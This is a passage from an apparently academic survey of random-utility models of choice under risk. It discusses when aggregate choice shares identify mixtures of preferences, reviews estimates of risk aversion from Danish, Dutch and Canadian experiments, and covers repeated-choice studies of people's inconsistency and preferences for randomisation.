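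Lin proves that choice shares still determine the joint distribution of utility and β. The difficulty is that both numbers make people cautious, and lotteries over the two best prizes are a way to separate them. Let the prizes be $0, $50 and $100, let u be the utility of $50, and suppose a person starts with a lottery that pays $100 with probability a and $50 otherwise. Its value lies between u and 1, so $100 is the only prize that does not disappoint. Now offer to replace a small part of the probability of $50 with a gamble between $100 and $0. The person accepts if the odds of $100 against $0 are better than

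a × u/(1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 + β)u/(1 − u)

When a is close to 1, these odds depend almost entirely on utility. When a is 0, they are 1 + β times as high. In between, they are a weighted average of the two.

Suppose that everyone in one population has β = 1, half with u = 1/2 and half with u = 2/3. In a second population, half have u = 1/2 and β = 3, and the other half have u = 2/3 and obey expected utility. The table gives the lowest odds that each half of each population accepts.

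| Starting lottery | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly $100 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| $100 or $50, equally likely | 1.5 and 3 | 2.5 and 2 |
| $50 for sure | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |

The top and bottom rows give the same shares in both populations, but in the middle row, at odds of 1.75 to 1, half of the first population accepts and nobody in the second does. In general, the choices at each value of a determine the distribution of one weighted average of u/(1 − u) and (1 + β)u/(1 − u). The distributions of all these averages together determine the joint distribution of the two numbers, by an argument similar to Cramér–Wold. The argument needs only weighted averages, not differences, because both numbers are positive.

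With more prizes, the starting lotteries still need to contain only the best two. All the lower prizes then disappoint equally, so β cancels out when people trade one lower prize for another, and these trades reveal the ratios of the lower prizes' utilities.

The theorem also lets researchers test individual behaviour with aggregate data. Expected utility is the case β = 0, so if the shares fit a population of expected-utility maximisers, no population with disappointment-averse members can fit them. This conclusion holds only within Gul's model, one of several that explain the common-ratio effect.

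### Betweenness and a second pair of populations

Expected utility and disappointment aversion are both special cases of betweenness preferences, which Eddie Dekel introduced in 1986. The definition of betweenness preferences keeps the other axioms of expected utility but replaces independence with the requirement that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. With three prizes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners are the prizes. The indifference curves of a betweenness preference are straight lines in this triangle but, unlike those of expected utility, they need not be parallel.

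This extra freedom is enough to destroy uniqueness. Consider two choices about whether to gamble with $50:

- A person has an even chance of $100 or $50, and can replace the $50 with an even chance of $100 or $0.
- A person has an even chance of $50 or $0, and can replace the $50 with an even chance of $100 or $0.

An expected-utility maximiser makes the same decision in both, because only the $50 is at issue. The types in Lin's 2020 counterexample have weighted utility, a theory in which each prize x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility:

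V = [sum of p·w(x)·u(x)] / [sum of p·w(x)]

Let the utilities of $0, $50 and $100 be 0, ½ and 1 for everyone. In the first population, half the people give $50 a weight of ½ and half give it a weight of 2. Everyone gives the other two prizes a weight of 1. The people with the lower weight value the first lottery at 0.83 if they keep the $50 and 0.75 if they gamble, so they keep it. They value the second at 0.17 if they keep the $50 and 0.25 if they gamble, so they gamble. The people with the higher weight gamble in the first lottery and keep the $50 in the second.

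Everyone in this population agrees that a lottery is better than a sure $50 exactly when it gives a higher chance of $100 than of $0. We can therefore create a second population by swapping how the two preferences rank lotteries worse than $50. Half the people now use the weight ½ for lotteries better than $50 and 2 for those worse than $50, and the other half do the reverse. The first group keeps the $50 in both choices, and the second gambles in both.

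In each population, half the people keep the $50 in each choice. The two populations also have the same choice shares in every other menu. If a menu contains any lottery at least as good as $50, everyone chooses among those lotteries, so only the upper parts of the preferences matter. Otherwise only the lower parts matter. As in Fishburn's example, each upper part and each lower part is equally common in the two populations. Yet in these two choices everyone in the first population violates the independence axiom and nobody in the second does.

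The coin toss that revealed joint choices under expected utility does not reveal them here. If people choose a plan for both decisions and a coin determines which decision counts, every plan gives $100 and $0 with equal probability, and $50 otherwise. Everyone in both populations is indifferent between such lotteries.

Recording both choices for each person would distinguish the two populations, since half of the second population keeps the $50 both times and nobody in the first does. Lin shows that joint choices across any number of menus identify the distribution, whatever preferences the model allows. This would take an enormous amount of data, but if everyone has weighted utility and there are three prizes, joint choices from three two-lottery menus at a time are enough.

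### Weighted utility with three prizes and with four

Each person in the second population uses two different weights for $50, so nobody in it has weighted utility. A researcher who assumes weighted utility can therefore exclude that population, and might hope that the assumption restores uniqueness in general.

With three prizes, it does. Suppose a person has a lottery that pays $100 with probability a and $0 otherwise. A small addition of $50 to this lottery is as good to them as an equally small addition of a gamble between $100 and $0 in which the chance of $100 is

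s = wu + (1 − w)a

where w and u are the weight and utility of $50. As a rises, s follows a straight line, from 0.25 to 0.75 for people with a weight of ½ and from 1 to 0 for people with a weight of 2. The two lines cross at a = ½. The choice shares show the crossing lines, but not whether each person continues straight ahead or turns onto the other line at the crossing. Weighted utility rules out turning. More generally, the shares reveal the distribution of every weighted average of the line's two endpoints, which is enough to determine their joint distribution, as it was for disappointment aversion.

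With four prizes, each person has two such lines, one for each middle prize, with starting points b₁ and b₂ and slopes d₁ and d₂. Lotteries over the best and worst prizes reveal the joint distribution of b₁ + ad₁ and b₂ + ad₂, but only with the same a in both. They don't isolate the distribution of a combination such as b₁ + d₂, and the Cramér–Wold theorem would require the distributions of all linear combinations of the four numbers. Lotteries that include the middle prizes add some information, but Lin proves that it isn't enough.

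The proof starts with a population whose four numbers have density f and adds a small multiple of another function h to it. To construct h, Lin takes a smooth bump Ψ and applies the following operator to it twice:

L = ∂²/∂b₁∂d₂ − ∂²/∂b₂∂d₁

The function h is positive in some places and negative in others, so adding it replaces some types of people with others while keeping the total the same. Integration by parts shows that these replacements don't change the distribution of indifference surfaces through each lottery, so the new population has the same choice shares in every menu.

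In this example, a researcher who wants only the average weight on each prize would still get the right answer. Since h involves four derivatives of Ψ, adding it leaves all the means, variances and covariances of the four numbers unchanged. The populations differ only in moments of fourth or higher order. The example doesn't show that every pair of indistinguishable populations is this similar.

The abstract of the 2020 paper states that choices identify the distribution of weighted utility when everyone prefers better prizes. It does not mention the number of prizes, but the formal result covers only three. The 2026 theorem confirms the result for three prizes and shows that it does not extend to four or more. Theorists like to work with three prizes because the lotteries fit in a triangle, but a uniqueness result proved there may fail when there are more prizes.

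Lin's earlier paper also describes a population of weighted-utility maximisers whose choice shares are indistinguishable from those of a population of expected-utility maximisers. The indifference lines of a weighted-utility preference all meet at one point outside the triangle. In the example, these points are spread evenly around a circle, and half the people at each point prefer lotteries further clockwise and half further anticlockwise. The individual departures from independence cancel out, so the shares satisfy all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms even though nobody in the population obeys expected utility.

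This example is a reason not to draw conclusions about individuals from a population that satisfies the axioms. But it requires some people to prefer $0 to $100. If everyone prefers more money and there are three prizes, the uniqueness result rules out such an example, because expected utility is the special case of weighted utility in which all weights are equal.

### When the probabilities are unknown

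People may also choose differently because they disagree about the probabilities. Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, considers people who share one utility function but hold different beliefs about which state will occur. The same kind of argument works because expected utility is linear in probabilities as well as in utilities. Asking people to choose between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and a known chance of $100, and varying that chance, reveals the distribution of beliefs about rain. Tickets that pay different amounts in several states reveal combinations of beliefs. Lu proves that menus of two options identify both the distribution of beliefs and the common utility function, up to its scale.

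The common utility function is a strong assumption, because pessimism and risk aversion are hard to tell apart when both vary.

In Lu (2021), *Random ambiguity*, people can also be unsure of the probabilities. Each person considers a set of probabilities possible and values an option by its lowest expected utility across the set, a rule known as maxmin expected utility. The table shows two populations with linear utility who can buy a ticket that pays $100 if it rains or one that pays $100 if it stays dry.

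| Group | Possible chance of rain | Value of rain ticket | Value of dry ticket | Coin toss between tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population, half | 30% to 50% | $30 | $50 | $40 |
| First population, half | 50% to 70% | $50 | $30 | $40 |
| Second population, half | 30% to 70% | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Second population, half | exactly 50% | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The first population disagrees about the weather, and the second disagrees about how much anyone can know about it. Offering each ticket against sure sums gives the same shares in both. A coin toss that decides which ticket a person receives separates them, because half of the second population prefers it to a sure $45 and nobody in the first does. Lu proves that menus containing such a lottery and a constant payment identify the whole distribution of belief sets. (In Lu's own two-state example, the formula for the second ticket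 should contain one minus the highest probability of the first state, not that probability itself, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

The result depends on how people think about the coin. Lu assumes that they value the toss at the average of the two tickets' values. They could instead reason that the coin gives them an even chance of holding the right ticket whatever the weather. The toss would then be worth $50 to everyone, and the two populations would look the same again.

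Larger menus can replace the coin. Suppose people choose one of the two tickets or a sure $40. Nobody in the first population takes the $40, because everyone values one of the tickets at $50, but half of the second population does. Lu proves that choices from such menus also identify the distribution, without any lotteries over tickets. These choices cannot show whether a wide range of probabilities reflects a person's dislike of ambiguity or how little they feel they know.

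### Rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, is one of the main alternatives to expected utility in applied work. It transforms the cumulative probabilities of a lottery before averaging the utilities, so people can give extra weight to the best or worst prizes. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, ask whether any mixture of such preferences could explain a given set of choice shares. Their theorem does not establish how many mixtures would fit.

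Their method is designed for a limited number of menus, for which Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms can be too weak. Suppose everyone chooses p over q, some people choose p′ over p, and nobody chooses p′ over q, where p′ is a mixture of p and a lottery that no menu contains. No menu includes another or is a mixture of another, so Monotonicity and Linearity don't restrict these shares. But anyone who prefers p′ to p, and p to q, should also prefer p′ to q, so no population with consistent preferences could produce them.

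Kashaev and Aguiar instead check every ranking of the lotteries, keep those that some utility function and some probability weighting could produce, and test whether a mixture of the remaining rankings fits the choice shares. They applied this test to 4,099 choices by participants recruited online. Every menu contained a sure 12 tokens and at least one of five risky lotteries. The experiment's designers built several of these lotteries as mixtures of others to make violations of independence easy to detect.

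The test rejected expected utility. If expected utility were true, sampling error would produce a fit at least this poor in only about 1.3% of samples. The test did not reject rank-dependent utility, with a p-value of 0.906. This is weaker support than it may seem, because rank-dependent utility includes expected utility as a special case and allows many more rankings. The paper's basic definition doesn't even require the weighting function to be increasing, although the paper shows how to add that restriction. The rejection of expected utility is more informative because the test allows for any mixture of utility functions and does not depend on CRRA or CARA.

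### Why counting parameters does not settle the matter

One might expect identification to fail when a model has too many parameters. The theorems for lotteries do not follow that pattern.

| Preferences allowed | Numbers per person, three prizes | Numbers per person, four prizes | Do shares identify the mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 3 | Yes |
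| Weighted utility | 2 | 4 | Only with three prizes |
| Betweenness | Unlimited | Unlimited | No |

Lin considers the possibility that disappointment aversion and three-prize weighted utility are identified because they add only one number to expected utility. But the proof for disappointment aversion uses only starting lotteries over the two best prizes, so the rest of the data might identify further parameters. Lu's model of ambiguity is a clearer exception to this explanation. With three or more states, a set of beliefs can have any convex shape, so no finite list of numbers describes it, yet the distribution of these sets is identified.

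Identification can also fail in a very small model, such as one that allows only the four preferences in the betweenness counterexample. Choice shares identify a mixture when one or more menus show how the parts of each person's preferences fit together. Under expected utility, mixtures of menus do this because each person's attitude to a prize is the same wherever the prize appears. Under disappointment aversion, β links a person's choices at one lottery to their choices at another. The four types have no such link between choices above and below $50, so more menus of the same kind cannot show which halves of a preference belong to the same person. Lin leaves open which general property of preferences guarantees that link.

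## Distributions of risk aversion estimated from lottery experiments

The uniqueness theorems assume that a researcher observes choices from infinitely many menus of lotteries. Experimenters usually have a few dozen choices per person, so they add assumptions about the utility function, the noise and the shape of the mixing distribution. Several teams have fitted different models to the same Danish data set, and comparing their results shows how much these assumptions matter there.

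### The Danish price lists

Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström published the experiment in 2008. Their 253 participants were a representative sample of the Danish population, and each was given four ten-row lists in the Holt and Laury format. The largest prize, 4,500 kroner, was worth nearly $700 at the time. The table gives the prizes and the CRRA cut-offs in the rows where the chance of the higher prize is 10%, 50% and 90%.

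| List | Riskier gamble (kroner) | Safer gamble (kroner) | Cut-off at 10% | Cut-off at 50% | Cut-off at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,850 or 100 | 2,000 or 1,600 | −1.71 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 4,000 or 500 | 2,250 or 1,500 | −1.45 | 0.47 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 4,000 or 150 | 2,000 or 1,750 | −1.84 | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 4,500 or 50 | 2,500 or 1,000 | −0.75 | 0.34 | 1.20 |

The first list is Holt and Laury's own, with 1,000 kroner in place of each dollar, so its cut-offs are the same as theirs. (For the third list, Keffert and Schweizer print the safer prizes of the second, but the lowest cut-off they report, −1.84, fits only 2,000 and 1,750.)

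Of the participants, 116 answered all 40 questions. The other 137 answered six rows of each list, and which six they saw affects what their choices can reveal. Someone who saw every row and always chose the safe option must have an ω above 2.21, but for 70 of those who saw six rows, always choosing the safe option shows only that ω is above 1.16.

### From a pooled estimate to a population

In the 2018 journal version of *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated a single set of parameters from all 7,928 choices. They estimated ω at 0.661 using additive noise on expected utility, and the centre of the distribution at 0.752 using a random parameter. Keffert and Schweizer reproduced both figures, and their standard errors give 95% intervals of about 0.60 to 0.72 and 0.67 to 0.83.

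The gap is wider for the most risk-averse fifth of participants, whose risk aversion Apesteguia and Ballester estimated at 1.465 with additive noise and 1.869 with a random parameter. One would expect the additive-noise estimate to be lower if, under that model, the probability of choosing the riskier option rises again at high levels of risk aversion.

Certainty equivalents make these differences easier to judge. Someone with ω = 0.661 values an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner at about 1,056 kroner, while someone with ω = 0.752 values it at 925. For the most risk-averse fifth, the two estimates imply 309 and 212 kroner. An insurer relying on the additive-noise figure of 309 would underestimate what these people would pay to avoid the gamble, although by less than the gap in ω might suggest.

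The random-parameter estimate also describes a whole population. The model assumes a logistic distribution, and the estimated precision λ is 2.495. The standard deviation of ω is therefore

π / (λ√3) ≈ 0.73

and the share of the distribution below zero is 1 / (1 + e^(2.495 × 0.752)), or about 13%. On this reading, 13% of Danes enjoy risk, 52% have an ω between 0 and 1, and 35% are more risk averse than that. The model also includes a tremble of about 5%.

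But the pooled likelihood treats every choice as a fresh draw of ω, even when the same person made several. Shuffling the choices in each row among the participants who answered it would leave the likelihood unchanged. The standard deviation of 0.73 therefore combines differences between people with inconsistency in each person's choices. The 13% is a share of draws, so the share of people who usually enjoy risk may be much smaller.

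The 13% estimate also depends on the logistic shape of the distribution, because a single precision parameter has to fit both tails and the middle. Many of the rows have negative cut-offs, though, so some choices provide direct evidence about this estimate.

### The logistic shape against a free one

In their 2020 study of 87 students, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the distribution of ω without assuming its shape. The maximum-likelihood estimate put everyone in ten of the 30 possible intervals of ω, with the median between 0.84 and 1.00. A logistic curve that matches the estimated shares below 0.44 and below 1.00 would put less than 2% of people above 4.71 and about 0.5% below −4.15, whereas the estimated shares were 36% and 12%.

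I would not conclude that a third of students are that risk averse.

The estimate changed with the conditions of the experiment. Among students who had only five to nine seconds to choose, 41% were above the highest cut-off, compared with 29% of those without a time limit. When Apesteguia and Ballester used only the menus of two lotteries, the share below −4.15 rose from 12% to 22%. When a menu contained options that no CRRA type would pick, people chose those options about a quarter of the time. Some of the weight in the tails probably comes from people who follow a simple rule, such as choosing the lottery with the highest minimum prize, or who answer carelessly.

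### One estimate per person

Pooling is unnecessary when each person has answered 24 or 40 questions. Keffert and Schweizer fitted five models to each of the 253 Danes separately, all with CRRA utility and a tremble. They first gave each person their own noise level and tremble, then repeated the fits using the same values for everyone. For each model, the table shows the pooled estimate and the number of people whose choices that model fitted best.

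| Where the randomness enters | Pooled ω (standard error) | Best fit, own noise | Best fit, common noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.661 (0.031) | 99 | 32 |
| Certainty equivalents | 0.738 (0.034) | 60 | 63 |
| Compensating premiums | 0.872 (0.049) | 104 | 47 |
| Risk aversion itself | 0.752 (0.042) | 102 | 51 |
| Contextual utility | 0.676 (0.033) | 68 | 60 |

No model clearly fits best. When each person has their own noise level, the model with noise on the premiums leads by two people, but it ranks fourth when everyone shares the same noise level. The counts in the third column add up to 433 because ties are counted under more than one model. For instance, 38 people answered exactly as an error-free CRRA maximiser would, and every model can reproduce their answers perfectly with the noise set to zero.

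The models differ in their sensitivity to the assumption that everyone has the same noise level. When noise is added to expected utility, this assumption puts nearly all estimates of ω between −1 and 1, and only 89 people's estimates stay within 0.2 of those obtained with individual noise levels. In each of the other four models, at least 199 people's estimates do. Researchers who want to measure the spread of risk aversion in a population should therefore avoid combining additive noise on expected utility with a common noise level, which hides much of that spread.

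Keffert and Schweizer describe one participant whose answers to three lists implied an ω above 1.16, while the fourth implied a value between 0.15 and 0.65. This person's estimates from the random-parameter and premium models are near 1. The likelihood for the model with noise on certainty equivalents has a second, higher peak, which gives an estimate of 3.23. In that model, very risk-averse people choose less reliably, so extreme risk aversion can explain the one inconsistent list.

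Another 14 people never contradicted CRRA utility but chose in line with a value beyond the last cut-off they were shown, 12 at the most cautious end and 2 at the least cautious. Any sufficiently extreme ω fits their choices equally well. Keffert and Schweizer set these estimates to 5 or −5, which is reasonable for a scatter plot but affects the average. Placing the 12 cautious people at 2.21 instead would lower the mean across all 253 participants by 0.13.

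Three participants always chose the safer gamble, even in the last row, where it paid less money. No increasing utility function allows this. The models still fit these choices perfectly by treating the participants as extreme risk lovers who choose the opposite of what they prefer every time. This gives the lowest possible ω to people who always played safe. Because a model can fit perfectly and still give a nonsensical estimate, it helps to check the tremble before trusting ω.

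### How much of the spread is between people

Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza (2024), in *Random Discounted Expected Utility*, used the Danish data to separate stable differences from fluctuation. They began with a calculation that requires no model of noise. A person who switches to the riskier gamble between the 50% and 60% rows of the first list has an ω between 0.15 and 0.41, so one can assign them the midpoint, 0.28. (The study's cut-offs differ slightly because it adds 118 kroner of daily wealth to every prize.) The four lists give four such values per person.

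Across all the values, the mean was 0.715 and the standard deviation was 0.833. The averages for individual people had a standard deviation of 0.608. Since 0.608² is 53% of 0.833², roughly half the variance seems to come from differences between people and half from variation within each person.

Even this overstates the stable differences between people, because an average of four erratic values still contains some noise. If a person's four values are independent draws around a fixed attitude, the variance of their average includes a quarter of the within-person variance. Once that is removed, differences between people account for about 38% of the total variance, with a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.66 within each person. If the distributions are normal, about 8% of people would be risk seeking on average, while 20% of the individual values would be below zero.

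The sample probably biases the split in the other direction. Apesteguia and colleagues kept 202 of the 253 participants. They excluded people who reported indifference in some tasks, as well as people who never switched in any of the lists about risk or never switched in any of a second set about delayed payments. People who never switch tend to have extreme attitudes, so including them would increase the differences between people.

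### Risk aversion and patience together

The second set of lists offered a smaller payment early or a larger one later. These choices depend on a person's discount rate δ, but also on the curvature of utility, since a person with sharply curved utility gains less from the extra money. With background wealth w, someone takes x₀ now over x₁ after a delay of T years when δ is at least

(1/T) × log { [(w + x₁)^(1−ω) − w^(1−ω)] / [(w + x₀)^(1−ω) − w^(1−ω)] }

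The formula applies when ω is not 1. In one of the paper's examples, a person with wealth of 100 chooses between 71.5 now and 80 in a year. They are indifferent if δ is 11.2% with linear utility, 8.7% with ω = 0.95, or 6.4% with ω = 2. Assuming linear utility therefore makes people look more impatient than they are.

In random discounted expected utility, risk aversion ω and the discount factor δ are drawn anew for each choice. Each value of ω implies a single cut-off in δ, so the choice probability is the share of δ above that cut-off, averaged over ω. Apesteguia and colleagues assume that ω and δ follow a bivariate normal distribution, which has five parameters. Two risk menus with different cut-offs identify the mean and standard deviation of ω. Three time menus that differ only in the delay, or only in one of the payments, identify the other three parameters.

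For the Danish sample, the estimated mean of ω is 0.781, with a standard deviation of 0.895, and the estimated mean discount rate is 12.5%. The standard deviation of ω is larger than the 0.73 from the logistic model. One likely reason is that the logistic model has a tremble to account for choices far from a person's usual attitude, whereas here the distribution of ω has to be wide enough to account for them.

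The estimated correlation between ω and δ is −0.96, which would mean that more risk-averse people are more patient. Much of this correlation may be an artifact of the estimation method. As the example above shows, a single decision about 71.5 now or 80 later fits either a high ω with a low δ or a low ω with a high δ. If ω fluctuates a great deal from one risk question to the next while choices about delay stay fairly steady, the model can fit both only if δ falls whenever ω rises. The simpler calculation from switching rows, which gives a correlation of −0.76, has the same problem because it combines each of a person's four values of ω with the same decisions about delay.

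Apesteguia and colleagues also fitted each person separately and compared the results with those from two additive-noise models. Their own model gave estimates close to those from the switching rows. Both additive-noise models gave average values of ω below zero, with standard deviations about ten times too large. In the first, which Holt and Laury used, choice probabilities depend on the ratio of the two expected utilities. With the usual CRRA formula, utilities turn negative when ω exceeds 1, so this model cannot estimate values above 1, although about a third of the participants seem to have them. The second, contextual utility, gave enormous estimates for many people who failed to switch in at least one list.

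This appears to contradict Keffert and Schweizer, who found that contextual utility agreed well with the rest, but the two studies are compatible if contextual utility works for people in the range that the cut-offs cover and fails for those near its ends. Keffert and Schweizer found the closest agreement in that range, and they moved every estimate beyond 5 or −5 back to that limit before comparing. The benchmark also favors the random-parameter model, because it treats each switching row as a draw of ω, which that model already assumes. In the pooled data, the random-parameter model fit only slightly better than its rivals, and it had one more parameter.

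The same model gives a very different distribution in a second experiment, by Andreoni and Sprenger, in which 80 people divided 100 tokens between an earlier and a later payment in each of 84 menus. Both payments could be uncertain. The estimated mean of ω was 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so about 39% of draws are below zero. Someone with a negative ω puts everything on one date. The model can therefore explain both the 48% of allocations that were all or nothing and why other people split their tokens. A model with additive noise could explain the extreme allocations only if everyone had convex utility, and it failed to predict many of the even splits.

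The parameter ω has different roles in the two tasks. In the token experiment it governs willingness to accept uneven payments over time as well as attitudes to risk, so a mean of 0.21 there does not contradict 0.78 in the Danish lists. This difference makes it unsafe to apply a distribution of "risk aversion" estimated from one kind of choice to another. The model also predicts the same allocations whenever the ratio of the two payment probabilities is the same, but participants violated this prediction, as the common-ratio effect would suggest.

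### Dutch and Canadian samples

Estimating more parameters per person requires more people or more questions. Von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (*Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behavior in a Broad Population*, 2011) studied a representative sample of 1,422 Dutch respondents who made choices for real money. Their model lets four parameters differ between people: the curvature of utility, loss aversion (the extra weight on losses compared with gains), a preference for learning the outcome sooner or later, and a tendency to choose at random. All four helped explain the choices.

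Von Gaudecker and colleagues put the noise on certainty equivalents. Keffert and Schweizer explain that this was a deliberate response to the problem of common noise, since certainty equivalents are amounts of money for everybody. The estimated distribution of curvature therefore depends on a judgement about the scale on which people make errors. Von Gaudecker and colleagues also caution that a small number of choices may not separate a person's noise level from their propensity to choose at random.

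Von Gaudecker and colleagues linked the choices to a detailed household survey that the same panel had answered. The parameters were related to people's socioeconomic characteristics, but these characteristics left so much variation in the parameters unexplained that the model still had to include unobserved differences between people.

Jagelka (2024), in *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?*, found something similar among 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices about risk and 48 about delay. The model has a random parameter with a tremble, but each person's ω varies around their own average, and both the average and the amount of variation differ across the population.

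With 55 choices per person, the pattern of inconsistencies can distinguish instability from trembling. Instability mostly changes choices whose cut-offs are near the person's average risk aversion, whereas a tremble is equally likely to reverse any choice, including one where one option dominates the other. The distinction depends on the assumed form of utility, which determines the cut-offs.

Jagelka found that five parameters for preferences and consistency explained about ten times as much of the variation in choices as nearly two dozen demographic and socioeconomic variables. Personality and cognitive ability explained more than demographics did, and together accounted for up to 60% of the variation in the parameters. A factor related to conscientiousness explained only 7% of the differences in average risk aversion but a third of the differences in its stability. People with high cognitive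 ability made fewer random errors.

These percentages describe a model's parameters after it has removed the estimated noise from both the choices and the questionnaire answers. When Jagelka counted safe choices and added up questionnaire scores, the correlations were low, as in earlier research. The structural model may have recovered a relationship that noise had obscured, but the estimated strength of that relationship depends on modeling the noise correctly. Additive noise on expected utility would have been a poor choice here, because the median student was in the region where it gets the effect of risk aversion backwards on more than 40% of the lottery choices.

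### Mixtures of theories

All the Danish estimates assume that everyone obeys expected utility. A finite-mixture model drops this assumption by allowing a small number of types, each with its own theory of choice. If type k makes up a share π_k of the population and L_k is the probability of a person's whole series of choices under that type, the likelihood for that person is

π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + …

The researcher estimates each type's share and parameters together, and can then calculate the probability that a given person belongs to type k. This probability is π_kL_k divided by the sum of the same product over all types, where π_k is the share of type k and L_k is the likelihood of the person's choices under that type. Modest differences between types become decisive over many choices. If each of a person's 40 choices is 1.2 times as likely under one type as under another, the whole series is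 about 1,470 times as likely.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper applied this method to two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment. In all three, roughly 20% of participants took probabilities almost at face value and behaved much like people who care only about the average payoff, while the rest weighted probabilities unevenly. In *Mixture Models of Choice Under Risk* (2011), Conte, Hey and Moffatt also let parameters vary among people of the same type. They similarly estimated that about a fifth of the population followed expected utility and the rest followed rank-dependent utility.

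The agreement is striking, but the shares depend on which theories the model includes. A person who weights probabilities only slightly unevenly could reasonably go in either group. Identifying the shares requires assuming that the population consists of a few distinct types, each with a particular form of utility and probability weighting.

If most people weight probabilities unevenly, the Danish estimates of ω partly reflect that weighting. Suppose someone has linear utility and always chooses consistently, but treats a chance p of the higher prize as if it were p², so that 50% feels like 25%. They would switch to the riskier gamble when p reaches 67% in the first list, 60% in the second, 67% in the third and 57% in the fourth. A researcher who assumed CRRA utility would infer ω values of 0.59, 0.82, 0.65 and 0.46. Their average, 0.63, is close to the pooled estimates for the whole sample,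 and their variation between lists looks like instability in the person's preferences. Their standard deviation is only 0.15, though, so this kind of probability weighting would explain little of the within-person standard deviation of 0.66.

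## Experiments that separate differences between people from noise

Repeating a choice, as in the earlier example of G and $50, helps separate differences between people from noise. If 60% of a group choose a safe option over a gamble and their attitudes are fixed, everyone will give the same answer the next time. If each person instead chooses the safe option with probability 0.6, independently each time, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% will repeat their answer. The Danish participants answered each question only once, so estimates of how much their attitudes fluctuated had to come from comparing different lists.

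Most groups probably lie between these extremes. Let θ be a person's probability of choosing the safe option, and suppose each person's answers are independent across rounds. The share of people who choose the safe option in all k rounds is then the population average of θᵏ, known as the kth moment of θ. An experiment with T rounds reveals only the first T moments. For example, the share who choose the safe option twice and then the gamble is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is the second moment minus the third.

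This can leave very different populations indistinguishable. In one population, 30% of people always choose the safe option, 20% always choose the gamble, and the other half choose the safe option with probability 0.6 each time. In the other, 64% prefer the safe option and 36% prefer the gamble, but everyone chooses against their preference about 14% of the time.

| Safe choice in every round | Half decided, half random | All decided, with slips |
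|---|---|---|
| One round | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Two rounds | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Four rounds | 36.5% | 35.0% |

No experiment with three rounds can distinguish these populations, however many people take part. Its results would be consistent with any share of people who always choose the safe option, from zero to 30%. A fourth round can distinguish them, but the difference is small. In the first population, 57.8% of people give the same answer all four times, compared with 54.9% in the second, so an experimenter would need about 1,200 people for this difference to be twice the standard error.

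### How often people change their answers

For decades, experimenters have asked people to repeat choices between lotteries. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people the same 100 questions on two occasions and used the answers to compare expected utility with its rivals. With two answers to each question, we can estimate two moments of θ for that question. This is enough to measure how often people switch, but not to distinguish a few very erratic people from many slightly erratic ones.

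In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) went further by varying the difficulty of the questions and the gap between repetitions. Their 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered ten questions three times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repetition. Each lottery had four equally likely payoffs in tokens worth five cents. In one hard question, students chose between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. In one easy question, they chose between a lottery paying 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens and one paying 5, 5, 5 or 31.

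On each of the four hard questions, 39% to 51% of students gave at least one answer that differed from their others. On each easy question and each question with a dominated option, at most 6% did. Overall, 90% of students changed an answer at least once.

If people had fixed attitudes and made no errors, almost none would have changed an answer between rounds. If everyone had answered the hard questions by tossing a fair coin, 75% would have changed their answer to any given one. On average, about 46% of people changed their answer to a hard question, which implies that someone facing the same hard question twice would switch about 30% of the time. Assuming people's answers were independent across rounds, at least 61% of the variance in these choices came from variation within people.

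A tremble can't account for this, because a fixed error rate would affect the easy questions just as much. Risk aversion that fluctuates from one round to the next explains it better. Under CRRA utility, the cut-off for the hard question above is about 0.53, so modest changes in ω could easily reverse the choice. For the easy question, the cut-off is about −20, and fluctuations are unlikely to move anyone's ω that far.

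### People who want to mix

In another part of the experiment, the students faced seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated. Even then, 71% of them changed their answer to at least one question, and on the hard questions the share was between 33% and 48%. Moods and tastes presumably change too little in a few seconds to explain this switching. Of the whole group, 61% switched both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were consecutive, while 23% switched only when they were far apart.

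Most of those who switched in consecutive rounds said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. They had no financial reason to diversify, since the experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round. In some rounds, students could pay a token to let a coin decide between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay for this, because a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both.

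Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their interpretation of the consecutive rounds depends on preferences staying the same throughout. A random-preference model that draws a new ω every few seconds could still produce the switching, but not subjects' willingness to pay for a coin flip.

A later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), collected similar findings from other experiments. In one by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 28% of people chose different lotteries when they had to choose twice from the same menu, knowing that chance would decide which choice counted. In another, participants could set the probability of receiving each option. When the options were a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, on average they wanted to randomise for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12.

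A researcher who fitted a random-parameter model to such a person's choices would conclude that their risk aversion, ω, fluctuates between about −0.36 and 0.48, although the person might have a stable wish to mix. Researchers have not settled how common that wish is. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to distinguish the explanations and attributed most mixing to stochastic choice, and only a small part to a strict preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options.

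### The dispute over choice proportions

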